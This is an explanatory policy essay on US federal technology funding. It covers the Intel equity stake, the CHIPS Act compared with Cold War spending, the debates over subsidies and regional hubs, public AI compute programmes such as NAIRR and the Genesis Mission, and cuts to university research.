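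The government's stake in Intel was the precedent for these stakes. On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the government would acquire 433.3 million of its shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. The money came from $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet received and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to supply chips for defence and intelligence. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Grabenstein (2025) explains in *What you need to know about the government's 10% stake in Intel* that the step was unusual because Intel was in no immediate danger of failing.

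Court papers from a shareholder lawsuit show that the administration pressed Intel hard to accept the deal. According to *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a WIRED report, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." Intel's board recorded that the proposed terms were unattractive but approved the deal two days later. The shareholder calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 10, 2026.

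The government also gave up its main means of holding Intel to its building plans. Commerce dropped the company's remaining construction and production milestones and agreed to treat its projects as complete once it had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce immediately counted all six projects as complete. The government's shares were worth $44.6 billion on July 15, 2026, five times their value in the deal. That is an excellent return for taxpayers on paper, but a share price is a poor measure of whether the country can make more of its own chips. O'Mara does not appear to have commented publicly on the stake.

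### How the Act differs from Cold War spending

O'Mara has compared the Act with the Cold War only briefly. At Hoover she said subsidies make large bets more feasible, as the Apollo programme did for the integrated circuit. The longer comparison that follows draws on her historical work, but the conclusions are not hers.

The Act's $50 billion for semiconductors is much less than the cost of Apollo, which was about $25 billion in the dollars of its time, or several times $50 billion today. Chapman wrongly describes the Act's funding as slightly more than Apollo's cost in real terms. The money is also small relative to the modern chip industry. Noahpinion's *Industrial policy starts with semiconductors* calculated that it would build only two to four of the most advanced factories, at $10 billion to $20 billion each. The grants can influence more plants than that because companies pay most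 of the cost themselves. Even so, the government is now a minor source of the industry's money, whereas in the early 1960s it was almost the only buyer of integrated circuits.

The hubs receive even less money. An average first-round award comes to about $8 million a year if a hub spreads it over five years. Stanford alone received $8.3 million in federal grants in 1960, when a dollar bought roughly ten times as much.

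Cold War support also lasted longer. The American Prospect's *Chips on the Table* (2025) calls the Act's semiconductor money a "one-time payment", while the defence economy supported Silicon Valley for about two decades. In a late 2022 podcast interview, published as Odd Lots' *Transcript*, O'Mara said that Lockheed laid off thousands of workers as defence spending fell at the end of the 1960s, and that the local press thought the boom was over. But by then chip makers had other customers. The newer programmes have had much less time to reach that point. Within three years of the Act, Commerce had cancelled the semiconductor centre's award and withdrawn money from six hubs, which makes it difficult for a university or company to plan around federal support.

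Another difference is that NASA and the Air Force bought chips, while the CHIPS Act mainly pays companies to build factories and leaves them to find buyers. Secure Enclave is an exception, but Congress set aside only $3.5 billion for it. Project Syndicate's *Silicon Valley or Demand Mountain?* argues that most attempts to copy the Valley lack the government demand that was essential to its birth. This objection is weaker for ordinary chips, which already have an enormous commercial market. It applies better to a hub working on quantum components or new reactors, because these technologies have few private customers and a subsidy cannot create more.

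Universities have a smaller role in the new system. Cold War agencies paid them directly for research that also trained people, whereas the Act's manufacturing money goes to companies, some of which use part of it for training. Universities are partners in the hubs, but the awards also have to cover business support, infrastructure and administration. The public research the Act authorized is the closest equivalent to Cold War science funding, but Congress left most of the funding for it to later appropriations.

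Cold War agencies concentrated research money in a few regions, whereas Congress designed the hubs to spread technology around the country. Silicon Valley's history is mostly evidence of what concentrated funding can do, so supporters of the hubs cannot cite it as proof that dispersal works. Atlanta's history is also a reason for caution, because defence money was not enough to create another Silicon Valley there.

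### The dispute over subsidies and hubs

Many economists object to chip subsidies in principle. Krueger (2022) accepts that the United States should diversify its sources of chips, but doubts that large subsidies and government management will keep American companies ahead. She also rejects the Act as a model for other industries. Alan Sykes, a professor at Stanford Law School, explains the usual fear that subsidies pay for projects whose expected returns do not cover their costs. Private companies would not build such projects on their own, and the country ends up with more expensive production.

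Sykes's argument is sound if the only benefits are commercial. The Act's supporters also want protection against losing access to foreign chips, and no company earns the full value of that protection. Some plants that lose money could therefore still be worth having. It is hard to know how much to pay for them, especially since companies know their own prospects better than officials do.

A company that wants a bigger grant has a reason to predict low profits. Commerce tried to counter this with profit-sharing agreements, which covered 27 of the first 40 projects and required companies to give the government part of any profit above a set threshold. Officials wanted honest forecasts when deciding how much to award, and did not expect to collect much. Commerce has since removed the agreements for two projects and revised the agreement for a third.

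Critics also object to the recipients' conduct. The Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* notes that GlobalFoundries announced $500 million in share buybacks after winning up to $1.5 billion in subsidies, and that Intel laid off 15,000 employees in 2024. American Compass' *Chipping Away* replies that opponents have changed their argument, saying in 2022 that chip companies were too profitable to need help and two years later mocking the government for backing a struggling one. This is a fair point about the debate, but it doesn't show that the subsidies worked. Some recipients may not have needed help, and others may have been unable to use it well.

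Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who led the Commerce office that awarded the subsidies, consider the programme a success. In ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing*, they discuss how it worked and whether the boom in chip factories would have happened anyway. They are judging their own work, but the completed milestones partly support them, since companies other than Intel are building what they promised. It is much harder to say how many of those plants the companies would have built anyway, or built abroad, without the grants.

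The main objection to the hubs is that they try to copy Silicon Valley. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Silicon Valley Model and Technological Trajectories in Context* (2024) finds that most such attempts have failed, often because governments misunderstood how the Valley worked or wanted quick, visible results. Dan Breznitz, a political economist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Innovation in Real Places* (2021) that most regions should not pursue venture-backed start-ups. He writes that the rewards go to a small group of people and that a region can do better by specializing in a stage of production that suits it, such as design, components or assembly.

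The hubs that Commerce chose in 2026 fit this advice fairly well. Missouri is to process local minerals and Maine is to make products from its forests, and neither plan depends on producing another Google. The programme's defenders can also say that it selects regions with existing strengths, where O'Mara thought the money might help. The size of the awards is harder to defend, because they may be too small to change a regional economy even if the hubs are well chosen.

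Chapman supports regional investment but worries about who will benefit. She argues that research universities, executives and senior officials usually plan clusters among themselves and leave out the communities they say they want to help. She notes that Black workers hold 9 percent of jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and Hispanic workers 8 percent. Philadelphia's planners made a similar mistake in the 1960s, when they cleared a mostly Black neighbourhood to attract white professionals. Chapman recommends first spending time and money on building trust with residents, which government programmes seldom fund.

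## Public money for AI research and computing power

O'Mara has said more about the companies that control artificial intelligence than about public funding for it. In *Where computing might go next* (2022), an essay first published in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, she treats the history of computing as American history in miniature and expects computing's future to depend largely on things other than computers.

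In 2023, as excitement about ChatGPT spread, O'Mara compared AI to many earlier technologies that had both fascinated and frightened people, such as the first digital computers, which she told Big Think Americans had called "electronic brains". She expected AI to automate some everyday tasks, eliminate some kinds of jobs, and solve some problems while making others worse. But it "isn't going to be the singular force that changes everything," she said in a Washington Post article excerpted by the History News Network.

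O'Mara's list of likely effects looks more cautious now than it did in 2023, because AI agents can finish long software tasks with little human help, which 2023 chatbots could not. It is still hard to judge whether AI "changes everything", because a technology's effects on the wider economy can take decades to appear.

O'Mara was more worried about competition between companies. If Microsoft and Google hurried to be first with AI-enabled search, she said, "that's when things get broken." In March 2023 she wrote that long-range innovation tends to come from institutions sheltered from the market. That is a reason to fund universities, but a private monopoly can also shelter research. AT&T, which had a monopoly on telephone service, owned Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947.

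In KQED's *The Broligarchy Pt 2*, an April 2025 podcast, O'Mara said Silicon Valley would have had no silicon if the Justice Department had not forced AT&T to license the transistor to other companies. This probably overstates the effect of the 1956 antitrust settlement, since AT&T had been selling transistor licences since 1952, though it did so while the case was pending. The example is still relevant to AI because it shows a government spreading an expensive private technology without paying for it. In the same interview, O'Mara said that leaving all the power with "a few companies and a few people" would kill innovation, and that regulation would not.

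### Why AI strains the Cold War comparison

AI companies depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and machine time needed to train and run their models. Private firms now pay for most of the compute used for the leading models. Federal orders were able to create the first market for chips, but AI already has an enormous market.

The usual figures come from *Innovation Lightbulb*, a commentary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The federal government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended doubling the federal figure every year, to $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Actual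 federal investment in fiscal 2025 was about a fifth of the recommended amount.

The two totals cover different twelve-month periods and measure different things. The federal total covers research and development but excludes the Pentagon. The private total is the money that investors put into AI companies, which spend it on sales staff and office space as well as research. It excludes most of what Google, Microsoft and other established companies spend from their own revenue. The gap would therefore probably be much smaller than 33 to 1 for basic research alone, and larger for computing power.

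Starting an AI company also takes more money than starting an earlier internet company did. Facebook raised $500,000 in seed funding and could build on free software such as Linux and MySQL, according to Project Syndicate's *Why AI Is Unlike Previous Tech Booms* (2026). AI companies need a lot of equipment, and the article cites a projection of more than $7 trillion in capital investment across the industry by 2030. It predicts that the need for capital will persist as the industry matures.

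O'Mara made a similar point in Marketplace's *Will DeepSeek disrupt American AI's first-mover advantage?* (2025), saying that Netscape and other early internet companies could start without a giant's backing, but the first AI companies had to turn to the large technology firms, the only ones with enough money and data centres. She had already argued in *Big Tech, But Bigger* (March 2024) that the internet disrupted the technology industry, while AI would make its largest companies stronger than ever. She also told Marketplace that spending at this scale was financially and environmentally unsustainable, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a reportedly much cheaper chatbot, pointed to a possible alternative. Spending has continued to grow since then.

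In O'Mara's Cold War history, the military helped young chip companies by buying their products at a high price. A federal agency that wanted to help a young AI company or a university would have to compete with the richest companies in the world for the same chips, and her history offers no close precedent for that.

### The National AI Research Resource and the Genesis Mission

One federal response is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which is meant to give researchers and students shared access to computing power, data and software that their own institutions cannot afford. Congress ordered a plan for it in a 2020 law, and in January 2023 the task force that wrote the plan asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot a year later. Researchers apply with their own projects, and successful applicants get time on a government supercomputer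 or a company's cloud service.

Even the full plan would have cost about $430 million a year, far too little to compete with the companies building the largest models, but it was not meant to. University groups can do useful work on much smaller budgets, such as testing an existing model for flaws or training a small one on medical images.

The pilot relies partly on contributions from companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. This stretches public money further, but some researchers seeking independence from the large companies still work on those companies' machines. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group critical of the industry, argues that developers' growing need for compute favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own the cloud infrastructure. Foster (2025), in *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, objects to three companies controlling the infrastructure. California has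 since passed a law to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department is to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The order included no new appropriation. In December, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia.

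NAIRR is closer to the Cold War system that O'Mara describes, in which universities competed for money and officials left the research to them. Under Genesis, the government selects national problems and works on them mainly through its own laboratories. Blank (2025) gives a reason to be wary of that approach in *How the United States Gave Up Being a Science Superpower*. He argues that Britain led in many sciences before the Second World War but afterwards relied on centralized government laboratories, which held back commercial use, while the United States paid universities and let companies develop the results.

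Britain also came out of the war with much less money, so its laboratories cannot be entirely to blame. The American laboratories hold machines and data that no university could assemble. Chris Mattmann, who spent 24 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thinks the country has neglected its national laboratories. He says in Haddad's *Funding the future*, a history of federal technology investment, that current policy relies on partnerships with technology companies when it could make fuller use of the laboratories and universities. Genesis gives the laboratories a central role but also depends on such partnerships, so it only partly addresses his complaint.

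O'Mara does not appear to have commented publicly on NAIRR or the Genesis Mission.

### The research cuts and the July 2026 report

The administration promoted AI while cutting the university research that AI has drawn on. Brookings' *Attacks on research and development could hamper technological innovation* (2025) notes that the president signed orders to strengthen American leadership in AI while his administration cancelled research grants, and warns that the cancellations will reduce the supply of trained people. UCLA's chancellor wrote that the administration had proposed cutting more than 4,000 grants nationally, worth $6.9 billion to $8.2 billion. Almost 800 grants at UCLA were stopped before a judge restored nearly all of them.

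Court victories have protected existing projects better than new ones. KUOW's *What does UW's disappearing research money mean for Seattle's innovation economy?* reports that new award money promised by the National Institutes of Health to the University of Washington, where O'Mara teaches, fell by 50 percent between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. Because the government was also slow to process grants, the money the university had in hand fell by 74 percent.

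These figures are for health research, and cuts to AI grants may be larger or smaller. But the two fields overlap. The university's Institute for Protein Design, for example, uses AI to develop proteins not found in nature and has produced 11 start-ups, one of which sold for over $1 billion. Fiona Wills, who runs the university's technology transfer office, told KUOW that scientists now put off starting companies because they are trying to save their laboratories.

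In July 2026 a White House report on science proposed moving federal money from academic research to technology and AI companies. Cold War agencies also gave private firms a great deal of research money, but they built up universities at the same time. Although O'Mara does not appear to have discussed the report, her view that federal grants helped computing mainly by training people suggests that the proposal could reduce that training. A company may do excellent research with the money, but it has much less reason to train people who will leave and compete with it.

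### Whether private money is enough

If companies will pay for high-quality AI research and share it, taxpayers may not need to fund it. CSIS wants more public spending but accepts that the private sector has largely funded the recent breakthroughs. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes how Google, Facebook and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on acquisitions and machine learning teams. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models.

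Distrust of officials who choose technologies is also long-standing. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which KQED quotes, that "centralized planning is doomed to fail." His objection has some force against a single national platform with goals set in Washington, but less against ordinary research grants, for which thousands of scientists propose their own projects. The Nation (2026) accuses Andreessen and his fellow investor Peter Thiel of backing the attack on public science and positioning themselves to profit from it, but this charge is about their motives and doesn't rebut his argument.

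Government can also be a poor customer. Klee Dienes, who flew medical evacuation helicopters for the Army in Iraq, told Haddad about radio software that opened to a blank screen and a menu of 17 numbered actions. He later worked out that the lowest acceptable bidder had built exactly the 17 items in the contract.

Economists' main argument for public funding is that research benefits people who did not pay for it. A company therefore spends less on research than would be best for society, even if it spends a lot. CSIS applies this argument to AI and names interpretability (the study of how models work internally), cybersecurity and privacy as areas where the public gain may be much larger than any one firm's. It concludes that public and private research complement each other, because companies build on early discoveries that governments paid for.

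Jenn Gustetic, who oversaw technology research funding at NASA, attributes the same gap to risk. She told Haddad that private investors will fund an untested product or business model but are much less willing to pay to find out whether a technology can work at all.

AI has a good example in the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of three-dimensional protein structures begun in 1971. Researchers needed more than 50 years to determine about 200,000 structures by experiment. Google DeepMind then trained a model that helped predict more than 200 million in about a year. No company would have funded 50 years of shared measurements in the hope of such a model. The example supports spending on data and laboratory work more than spending on public compute, which DeepMind did not need.

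Supporters of public research tend to choose examples like this one and seldom count the projects that led nowhere. Julia Lane, an economist who used to help run the National Science Foundation, makes this criticism, though she strongly supports research funding. She told KUOW that agencies "just kept writing checks" without measuring well what the public got in return, and she proposes a nonpartisan centre to collect the evidence. Better measurement would help settle how much to spend, but it would be less useful for research whose value takes decades to appear, such as the public work on GPS. According to a 2019 study, that work had brought American companies $1.4 trillion in benefits, about 90 percent of it after 2010.

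### Defence money in university AI research

The $3.3 billion excludes defence, one of the field's oldest sponsors. The first AI program came partly from the RAND Corporation, which worked mainly for the Air Force, and DARPA, then called ARPA, sponsored the MIT project behind the first chatbot, ELIZA. CSIS understates the military's part when it credits agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health with early experiments that included these two. Haddad writes that defence agencies also paid for early neural network experiments in the late 1950s.

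Critics of this arrangement worry mainly about how it shapes which questions researchers study. An agency announces what it wants, professors write proposals to match, and their students become experts in the subjects that get funded. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct connection to a military function, and over the next decade the department's research agency pressed AI scientists for more practical results. The agency's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983, organized much of its AI work around military goals such as building an assistant for fighter pilots.

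Military sponsors have also taken risks that others refused. The former White House official Tom Kalil recalls that DARPA funded Moderna's work on infectious disease years before COVID-19, when many other agencies doubted it was worth funding. He also helped DARPA get authority to hold competitions for self-driving cars. A Stanford team won in 2005, and Google later recruited its members to start the project that became Waymo.

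The Pentagon can therefore pay for research that ends up in civilian life, but it chooses subjects for its own reasons. It has much more interest in cybersecurity than in protecting people's privacy, although CSIS considers both underfunded. If civilian agencies keep shrinking, university AI researchers will have to rely more on the military or the large technology companies, and neither has much reason to pay for research that might limit its own use of AI.
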